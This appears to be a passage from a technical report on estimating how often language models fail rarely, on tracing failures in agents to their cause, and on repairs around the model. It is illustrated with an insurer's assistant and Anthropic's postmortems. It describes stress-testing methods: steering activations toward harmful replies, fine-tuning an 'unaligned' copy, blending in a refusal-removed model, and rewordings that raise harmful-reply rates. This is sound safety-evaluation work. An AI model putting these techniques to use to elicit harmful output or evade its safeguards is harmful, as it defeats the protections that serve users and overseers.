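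Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because a failing input can be practically impossible to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

The comparison measures accuracy with a fixed number of runs, so it doesn't provide a figure for runs saved. The importance sampling methods also require the exact probability of every input, which a company can calculate for random strings but not for its customers' messages.

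### Steering or retraining a model to fail

For larger models, researchers have mostly studied how often a fixed input produces a bad reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Four of the models had one to eight billion parameters, and the fifth, Phi-4, was somewhat larger. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next piece of text, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

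To build a proposal, they computed the difference between the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the model's activity during text generation to make harmful replies more likely. They kept the proposal close to the original model by mixing the two models' probabilities and by steering only the beginning of each reply. They searched over these settings and selected the proposal that would give the most stable estimates. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

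Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. They also found that a harmless-looking rewording of one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in seven million to one in 700. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the subject. The researchers then used estimates for 30% of a collection of 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest, which combines importance sampling with the kind of forecast that Jones and colleagues make.

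This approach needs the model's weights and some examples of the failure. The tests covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and they didn't include conversations or agents.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can work without examples of the failure. It trains a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, guided by a signal that changes smoothly as the copy gets closer to failing. A penalty for departing from the original model keeps the importance weights from becoming too uneven, and the software adjusts the penalty during training based on how even they are.

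The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. The tests covered more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events in which particular pieces of text appeared, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, typically 95% of repeated estimates, each made from 128 replies, were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

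Such events are easy to verify but far simpler than most failures that companies care about. For a failure such as telling a customer that an unpaid claim was paid, someone would have to design a smooth signal that rises before the failure occurs. Training can also focus on the version of the failure easiest to find and neglect others, as in the example with forms A and B.

Another approach repeatedly rewrites one reply instead of building a new proposal. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a generated story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and use a formula to decide whether to keep the change. Repeating these steps gradually leads to more unusual stories and lets them calculate how rare those stories are. They used the method to find out how often an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories produced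 text that was hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Many developers also have a version of the model that fails often, such as one from before safety training. Pernice and Aranguri combine the two versions' logits:

logits = α · logits_original + (1 − α) · logits_less_safe

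This gives the less safe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The researchers measure the failure rate at values of α where failures are common and extrapolate to α = 1. In their experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly linear in α wherever the rate was below 50%.

Suppose the combined model fails in 10% of runs at α = 0.5, in 1% at 0.6 and in 0.1% at 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is one in a million. If the slope were 10% steeper from 0.7 onwards, the true rate would be half the forecast.

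Pernice and Aranguri used the open model Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered so that it no longer refused requests. From 200 harmful requests, they took those that the original model had refused in all of 100 runs, and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. But the test measures how well a method ranks requests, so a method that overestimated every rate by a factor of ten could still do well. Their method also did better than importance sampling, though for that comparison the researchers took replies directly from the altered model and didn't tune the proposal as Angell and colleagues had.

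ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), from Reichherzer and colleagues, uses a similar path for models that developers have fine-tuned to fail less. One test case is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write comparisons of secret codes that don't leak information through timing. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand runs typically contain no failures, and measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning takes a few hundred thousand runs.

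The method has three steps:

1. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's probabilities and continues past the original model until failures become common. This is the same operation as model diff amplification, but with the direction of training reversed.
2. It looks for a suitable amount of amplification by measuring how far the probabilities have moved, which requires no grading.
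3. It grades one batch of runs at that setting and uses the failed runs to calculate both the failure rate and how fast the rate changes with amplification.

The third step works because the software can calculate how quickly each failed reply becomes more probable as amplification increases. The average over the failed replies is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so one batch provides enough information to draw the line:

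log(rate at target) ≈ log(rate in batch) − distance · slope

In the test case, 124 of 1,024 amplified runs failed (12.1%). The fine-tuned model was 5.5 units away. With an illustrative slope of 1.7, its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 · e^(−9.35), or about one in 95,000.

With up to about 1,000 graded runs, ALE estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates the researchers had measured directly. Importance sampling estimates from the same runs were more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, but were sometimes far off for longer functions that could fail in several. ALE needs full access to both versions of the model, and it works only if the failure becomes common somewhere along the path and the line stays nearly straight.

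### Splitting unfinished replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted ensemble sampling from physics. The method uses only the original model. It generates many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies the more likely ones and drops some of the others. Each group keeps its total weight, so the copies don't distort the estimate.

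Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 1%, and two of them seem to be heading towards a false statement about a payment. The software makes 50 copies in total from these two, each with a weight of 0.04%, and reduces the other 98 replies to 50. If five of the 50 copies make the false statement and none of the other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. A direct sample of 100 replies would most likely have contained no failures.

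The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, but a poor grouping doesn't improve efficiency. The researchers grouped replies partly by the model's internal activity, which can indicate early on whether a reply will be unsafe. They report better efficiency than ordinary sampling on safety tasks with both small and modern large models. If the definition of the failure changes, for example because a company's criteria drift during grading, a developer can regrade the finished replies and get a new unbiased estimate. A proposal trained for the old definition, by contrast, may rarely produce failures that fit the new one.

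### Scoring the estimates

The savings reported for these methods can't be compared directly, because the researchers measured them differently. Even for a single true rate, the choice of error measure can decide which estimate looks best. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. The table shows squared error as a multiple of the true rate squared, the squared error of the base-10 logarithm, and the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used:

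| Estimate | Squared error | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The Itakura–Saito loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. It penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor, which makes sense for dangerous failures. Squared error penalizes the overestimate more, so a method that always estimated zero would score better than one whose estimates were ten times too high.

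The infinite values are a practical problem because several methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer who knew the true rates wouldn't need to estimate them. Their alternative, for a true rate q and an estimate p, is

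loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is above about 1.5, underestimates are penalized more heavily.

They used it to compare quadratic logit decomposition with a new method of their own, again on models with one to four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method. The insurer might accept an estimate ten times too high for the rate of false statements about payments, but not for the rate of a minor formatting error that would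 take weeks to fix.

Yang and colleagues also note that a method that is occasionally wrong by a huge factor, like the proposal that almost never produced form B, can look accurate in a short test that happens to contain none of those errors. They therefore repeat each estimate many times and report the error that 95% of the repetitions stay below. Measuring the error still requires knowing the true rate, so researchers can only check the methods on failures whose rate they can measure some other way. That is why most tests of extremely rare events use small models or simple events.

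### Which methods a developer could use now

Jones and colleagues' forecast is the most practical for a company that rents its model, because it can work with sampled replies and they tested it on commercial models. But sampling is affordable only when the worst test inputs already fail fairly often. Their experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used at least a million replies for a single failure, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. The insurer could spend less by sampling a few replies to every message, then many more to only the messages that look risky. It should treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate that applies only to the kinds of input in its test set.

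A company that fine-tunes an open model has more methods to choose from. ALE suits a failure that the fine-tuning was meant to suppress, and its estimates have the best published check against actual rates on a model of useful size. For a failure unrelated to the fine-tuning, Angell and colleagues' steered proposals are a reasonable option if the company has examples of the failure. In either case, the company should first test the method on a failure common enough to count directly. Pernice and Aranguri's method is simple to set up and good for deciding which requests need closer testing, but their results don't show that the rates it estimates are accurate.

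Weighted ensemble sampling is promising because it needs no second model, but it still needs a good early sign of failure. Iterative unalignment has reached much rarer events than the other methods in this group, but these were mainly simple events in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The methods of Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Dorman and colleagues are still research tools, tested on very small models.

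None of these studies measured the failure rate of an agent that makes dozens of tool calls while a customer responds to it. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method would extend to multi-turn conversations, and Angell and colleagues give a formula for this using a simulated user, but neither group tested it. For an assistant that can issue payments, the insurer would do better to estimate the rate of a more common warning sign, such as preparing a payment without checking the claim, and have other software block the payment itself.

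## Finding the cause of a failure

Once the insurer knows how often its assistant gives a wrong payment date, it has to find out why. The cause may be a written rule, a training example, one step in a long run, or a fault in the surrounding software, and developers have different tools for each.

### Tracing a conclusion to a rule

In the 1970s Randall Davis, then at Stanford, built TEIRESIAS, a program that helped physicians correct MYCIN, a rule-based system that gave medical advice. MYCIN recorded the rules it applied in each consultation, so TEIRESIAS could trace a wrong conclusion back through the rules that produced it. If an expected conclusion was missing, TEIRESIAS looked for rules that could have produced it and showed which condition had failed in each.

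In a simplified example with an invented patient, MYCIN names *E. coli* as the likely cause of a blood infection, and the physician objects that it should also have included *Bacteroides*. TEIRESIAS displays a rule that could have produced that conclusion. The rule gives evidence of strength 0.7 for *Bacteroides* if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut. The patient meets the first two conditions, but MYCIN had no conclusion about where the organism entered. The physician then sees that no rule about the point of entry mentions recent bowel surgery, which this patient had, and types in a rule that does. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with existing rules on the same subject and prompts the physician about any condition they usually contain that the new one lacks. Finally, it reruns the case to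 check that *Bacteroides* now appears.

TEIRESIAS couldn't judge whether the new rule was medically correct, and rerunning one case couldn't show that other patients' diagnoses were unchanged.

### Tracing an output to training examples

A trained model has no such list of rules, but developers can ask which training examples led to an output. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million training runs.

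Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. The gradient ∇L is a list with one number per parameter, each showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change to the model that makes z more likely also makes z′ more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a single example can move the parameters further there.

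In a model with one parameter, suppose the gradients are 2 and 3 and the curvature is 6. The influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. With 1,000 training examples, removing z would raise the loss on z′ by an estimated 1 / 1,000 = 0.001. If z′ is a wrong answer, a high influence means z helped to cause it.

The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large networks earlier. It also measures the effect of only one example at a time. If 50 staff transcripts all teach the same mistake, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to calculate or invert.

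*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made the calculation possible for large language models by approximating H. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of that work, the highest-ranked examples tended to resemble the output more in surface features than in meaning. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger and colleagues also review a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

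In their own, more controlled test, they chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one small model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences containing it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the first model had learned the answer from the removed sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

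For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best result with the largest model was about 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". About two-thirds of the top sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris but not France. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one only once, although influence estimates vary between training runs.

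An insurer that has fine-tuned a model on staff transcripts can therefore use influence scores to find transcripts that may have caused the failure, but not to prove that they did. It could start with a keyword search for transcripts in which employees ask for the policyholder's confirmation, then add the transcripts with the highest influence. If it retrains without these and the failure rate on bereavement conversations drops well below 40%, they were probably part of the cause. A company that rents its model can't take any of these steps.

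### Naming the step that made an agent fail

An agent's visible error may come long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the insurer's assistant searches for a policy under the widow's name at step 3, finds nothing, and tells her at step 9 that her husband had no cover. A developer who looks only at step 9 may try to reword the refusal. Failure attribution means identifying the component or step that caused a run to fail, which here is the search at step 3.

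*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting that step, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. A misspelled name in an internal note, for example, would be an error but not a decisive one. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language model agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them. When GPT-4o did the same job, it was best at naming the agent when it read the whole trace at once (53.5% accuracy) and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time (14.2%). The step result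 was barely better than chance, since random guessing, averaged in the same way, would score about 12% for the step and 21% for the agent.

The methods were more useful when their results were counted across many runs. For the one system with many failed runs, each method correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though many of the individual labels were wrong. A company could use these counts to decide which component to examine first.

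Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer runs, which average 29 steps. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at naming the right step in short runs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 was best in long ones (39.3%). The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the 39.3% is 11 correct out of 28, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 24% to 58%.

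Zheng and colleagues also found that small models may contain more information about the failing step than their written answers show. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the model's best written answers. But in *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such activity showed only limited separation between the failing step and other steps, and they had to train another model to make the separation clearer.

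### Comparing, training, tracing and rerunning

A model that reads one failed trace can mistake a conspicuous problem for the cause. In one Who&When run, agents looking for a student paper about feeding a dragon got the wrong results from a badly described web search at step 3. The model reading the trace identified a later step, containing the words "file not found", as the cause. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a method that reruns the failed task several times and compares the runs. In this case, the bad search appeared often in the failed runs, while successful runs used a better one.

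Programmers have long compared test runs in this way to find faulty lines of code. A common formula is

suspicion = f / √(F · (f + s))

where f is the number of failed runs containing the step, s the number of successful runs containing it, and F the number of failed runs in total. Suppose the insurer reruns the widow's case ten times and six runs fail. The search under her name appears in five failures and one success, which gives 5 / √(6 × 6) = 0.83. Opening the claims file appears in all ten runs and scores 6 / √(6 × 10) = 0.77, so the search ranks first. FAMAS uses a more elaborate formula that also allows for how often each agent acts. It named the right step in 29.4% of the Who&When failures, up from about 19.7% for the best earlier method. If every rerun fails in the same way, though, there is no successful run for comparison, and a step that merely follows from the error can look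 as suspicious as the error itself.

Another approach is to train a model to find the failing step, which takes many labelled failures. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes how its developers produced more than 2,000 automatically. They inserted errors into successful runs, and if a run then failed, they knew the inserted error was the cause. They also corrected steps in failed runs to find which correction led to success. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the results. *StepFinder* (2026) describes another model trained for this task, which gives more weight to early steps and did significantly better on Who&When than the language model judges it was compared with.

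Causal graphs show which steps depend on earlier ones. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The graph links these steps in order, so the software can check only those three for the error. It chose step 16, as the human annotators had.

AgentTrace (Wang, 2026) builds a similar graph from the logs. It starts at the visible error, collects the earlier steps connected to it, and ranks them with a formula rather than a language model. In a test on 550 synthetic failures, it ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But ranking steps only by measures of their position achieved 87.3%. The program that generated the failures had put 60% of the errors at steps 2 and 3 and only 10% at step 7 or later, so the formula may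 partly reflect that placement. Wang argues that early planning mistakes also matter most in real systems. This pattern is plausible, but measuring its strength requires real failures.

The approach closest to Zhang and colleagues' definition is to change the suspected step, rerun the agent from there and see whether it succeeds. DoVer, a method that Zheng and colleagues mention, does this. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) provide the best evidence for such checks in *TrajAudit*. They labelled the earliest decisive error in 102 failed runs by coding agents. They then corrected the labelled step in a random sample of 30 and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. This supports the labels, although correcting some other step might also have worked. The researchers had also excluded runs that failed more than one test, so the remaining cases probably had clearer causes than most.

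A single successful rerun proves little if the failure is random. If the assistant fails in 40% of runs from step 3, a rerun with no correction succeeds 60% of the time. The insurer should rerun the unchanged and the corrected version 20 times each. Eight failures in the unchanged version and none in the corrected one would be strong evidence that the correction works, because a difference that large would have a probability of about 0.3% if the correction had no effect.

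| Method | What it uses | Tested on | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | One trace | Who&When | 14.2% |
| FAMAS | Repeated runs | Who&When | 29.4% |
| Best models in 2026 | One trace | Part of Who&When | 52.4% (short), 39.3% (long) |
| AgentTrace | Graph of one trace | 550 synthetic failures | 94.9% |

AgentTrace's large lead over the others doesn't show that it would do better on real failures, because each synthetic failure has one known cause and a complete log. Real failures often happen only when two mistakes combine, and people may disagree about which to blame. Even among the 28 synthetic cases that AgentTrace got wrong, 12 had more than one plausible cause. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury,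 2026), an overview from August, still describes the best models' accuracy as modest.

The cause may also lie outside the agent's decisions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 275 runs from five agent systems, most with a deliberately added fault, such as a failed tool, a slow response or a misrouted request. The faulty runs can be compared with fault-free runs on the same input, which makes the effect of the fault easier to see. Real faults don't come with a fault-free run for comparison, and sometimes several occur at once.

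### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent enough that the company investigated and found three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

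The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

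The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The history of the third went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text, even with sampling set to always choose it. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a difference in numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, different parts of the program could rank different pieces of text as most probable.

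In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable pieces of text, and this method returned completely wrong results for some configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

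A very small test program isolated the fault by running only the suspect operation, which gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on the TPU. The company switched to the exact method. It confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and undid the change for Opus 3 after seeing complaints that fitted the same pattern. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

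Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The small share of affected requests would also have made the decline hard to see. If misrouting made an answer 20 percentage points less likely to be correct, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by 0.16 points, while chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test with 80% accuracy.

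Diagnosis was slow because the three faults had different symptoms on different models and hardware, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change. The company's privacy controls slowed the work further.

### Three product changes at Anthropic in 2026

Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces them to three changes in the software around the models:

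| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour of inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster resumption | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Lower coding quality |

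The first was a deliberate trade-off. In internal tests, it had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, but users preferred the better results, so the company restored the old setting.

The second was a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. A cache makes requests cheaper by storing the processed text of recent ones, but it no longer holds that text after a long pause. The engineers therefore decided to remove old reasoning once, when a session resumed after more than an hour. Instead, the software removed it on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message during a task, even the reasoning for that task could disappear. The model continued working with less and less record of why it had started. Anthropic believes the missing text also prevented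 the cache from working properly, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which most automated tests don't cover unless someone deliberately simulates the wait. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, the company gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code to review, along with the related code it needed for context, and it found the bug, which Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

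The third change had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. On one test, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers removed the limit immediately.

Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. Both reports are the company's own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But a company defending its reputation is unlikely to invent such embarrassing faults, and the explanations fit the mix of symptoms users reported.

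### A practical order of checks

The two incidents suggest starting with easy checks that can rule out the surrounding software as the cause. But they are only two cases from one company, so the order below is a rule of thumb.

**Reproducing the failure.** If a customer received a wrong payment date, the insurer should first read the trace, which may show that the lookup returned an old record. If the trace doesn't explain the error, a developer can rerun the request many times with the recorded tool results, then with live tools. If the failure occurs only with the recorded results, that suggests the cause is in the data the model received. If it occurs with neither, the test may lack some condition of real use, such as an hour's pause, or the failure may be too rare to appear in that many runs. Once the developer can reproduce the failure, they can remove everything that isn't needed to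 trigger it, leaving a small test like the one that exposed the TPU fault.

**Comparing versions.** If the last good version and the current one differ by 16 changes, testing the version halfway between them shows which half contains the cause. Four such tests identify the cause if a single change is responsible. Random failures require repeated runs of each version tested. For example, if the faulty version fails in 10% of runs and the good one in 1%, the developer can run each version 100 times and call it faulty if it fails at least five times. That rule misses a faulty version about 2% of the time and wrongly blames a good one less than 1% of the time. When several faults overlap, this search may not find the causes, so it helps to sort complaints by date, model and platform first.

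**Developers can remove one component at a time** to see which ones contribute to a failure. Suppose a line in the insurer's instructions requires the assistant to verify the policyholder's identity before discussing a claim. The developer can run 100 bereavement conversations with the line and 100 without it. If failures fall from 40 to 5 without it, the line contributes to the problem, and the model's tendency to treat the writer as the policyholder isn't the whole explanation. If two components can each cause the failure on their own, removing only one won't stop it. The developer then has to start from a minimal system and add the components back one by one. These tests should include old workarounds, since removing one may expose another fault.

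**Checking the model comes last.** The developer can resend the exact text the model received, without the rest of the harness. If the failure rate stays the same, the model or the supplier's software is responsible. A customer can't see inside the supplier's systems, but may be able to send the same requests to the same model through another cloud provider. In the worst hour of the 2025 incident, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but it never affected more than 0.18% of those sent through Amazon's service. A large difference between providers would have pointed to the servers, because the model was the same on both.

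## Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Once a developer knows why a system fails, the quickest repair is usually in the software, instructions or working rules around the model. The insurer can add an instruction to its assistant this afternoon and remove it tomorrow if it causes trouble. Retraining takes longer, is harder to undo and can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. A company that rents its model may be limited to repairs around it, because it can't access the weights. But these repairs rarely give the model an ability it lacks, and many work only if the system detects when they should apply.

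### From a code fix to a smaller operating domain

The narrowest repair is to correct ordinary code or a tool. If the assistant gives wrong payment dates because a cache holds old records, a programmer can make the cache expire sooner. This takes some programming time and makes lookups slightly slower. Unlike an instruction, a correct code fix works every time. But it can expose a fault that the old code was hiding, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround in 2025.

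Fixes to the code around a model are underrated. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFixer* that nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems involved parsing, where the surrounding software can't read the model's output, for example because a bracket or a field is missing. They changed IBM's agent system CUGA to try a strict reading of each output first, then increasingly tolerant ones. A tolerant reading can misread the output and pass on a plausible but false value.

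Changing the instructions takes almost as little effort, but a new instruction lengthens every request and can affect conversations that already went well. The model may not follow it, may apply it in the wrong situation, or may receive another instruction that conflicts with it. In CUGA, some of the worked examples contradicted the guidelines they were meant to illustrate.

If the model lacks a fact, the developer can supply it through retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passage to the request. Someone has to write the documents and keep them current. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage or returns an outdated one, or when the model doesn't use the passage it was given. If the search succeeds for 90% of questions and the model answers 95% of those correctly, retrieval produces a correct answer about 86% of the time.

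An output check examines each reply before the customer sees it. A rule costs little to run and is predictable. For example, it can block requests for the policyholder's confirmation when the records contain a date of death, but it fails if nobody has recorded the death yet. A judge model can read the whole conversation, but it delays every reply and raises false alarms. The insurer's judge would stop 635 conversations a day, nearly all of them good. Having staff take them over at $12 each would cost $7,620 and prevent 36 failures worth $10,800. Having the assistant rewrite the flagged replies would cost less, but the same model may repeat its mistake.

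Passing a case to a person requires no new ability from the model except recognising the case. It takes staff time for every conversation passed on, including those the assistant would have handled well. It fails when the assistant doesn't notice that it should pass the case on, when customers wait too long, or when the employee makes a mistake too.

The broadest repair is to exclude the situation from the operating domain. The insurer could stop its assistant from answering any life-insurance questions. It would then lose the benefit of the life-insurance conversations that used to go well, and it would still need a reliable way to identify life-insurance questions.

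### An instruction or a handover

Suppose the insurer has 100 conversations a day about deceased policyholders and must choose between two repairs. It can instruct the assistant to verify the writer's identity and never ask for the dead person's confirmation, or it can have these conversations handed over to staff. Both repairs depend on the assistant recognising the death, which it does in 90 of the 100 conversations. In the other ten, the writer only implies it, and the assistant mishandles six of them under either repair.

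With the instruction, the assistant also mishandles four of the 90 bereavements it recognises, while staff make no mistakes. It wrongly detects a death in 0.1% of the 19,900 ordinary conversations, or about 20 a day. Each false detection costs $3 if the assistant carries on alone and $12 if it hands over to staff. A mishandled bereavement still costs $300. As before, the figures are invented.

| | Mishandled bereavements per day | Conversations passed to staff | Daily cost |
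|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40 | 0 | $12,000 |
| New instruction | 10 | 0 | $3,060 |
| Handover | 6 | 110 | $3,120 |

Either repair saves almost $9,000 a day, and the difference between them is too small to matter. The costs depend more on the assumptions than on the choice of repair. If the assistant wrongly detected a death in 1% of ordinary conversations, the instruction would cost about $3,600 a day and the handover about $5,300. The failure rate is also uncertain. Four failures in 90 test conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%, and at 11% the instruction would cost nearly $4,900 a day.

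The insurer can start with the handover, which doesn't rely on the assistant following a new instruction, and meanwhile test the instruction by replaying recorded conversations with it in place. The instruction is cheaper if the assistant fails on fewer than about 4% of the bereavements it recognises ($12 divided by $300). By the rule of three, 75 replays without a failure would support a rate that low. Neither repair helps with the six failures where the assistant misses the death. For those, the insurer needs a better way to recognise deaths, such as checking public death records at the start of each claim.

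### Letting software improve the instructions

Developers usually improve instructions by trial and error. Researchers at Stanford automated part of this work with DSPy, which they released in 2023. The developer writes the steps of a program and a function that scores its results. DSPy runs the program on training cases, collects successful runs as worked examples, and searches for the examples and wording that give the highest score.

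A score tells the software that a run failed but not why. GEPA, a method from 2025, adds a language model that reads the traces. It repeats this loop:

1. Run the current instructions on a few training cases and record the traces, scores and any written feedback.
2. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and revise the instructions.
3. If the revision does better on the same cases, test it on a larger set.
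4. Choose the next version to revise from those that scored best on at least one case of the larger set.

The last step helps with edge cases because a version that handles a rare case unusually well can be kept even if its average score is mediocre, and later revisions can build on it. The GEPA paper reports that the method beat a common form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, by up to 20 percentage points while using up to 35 times fewer runs.

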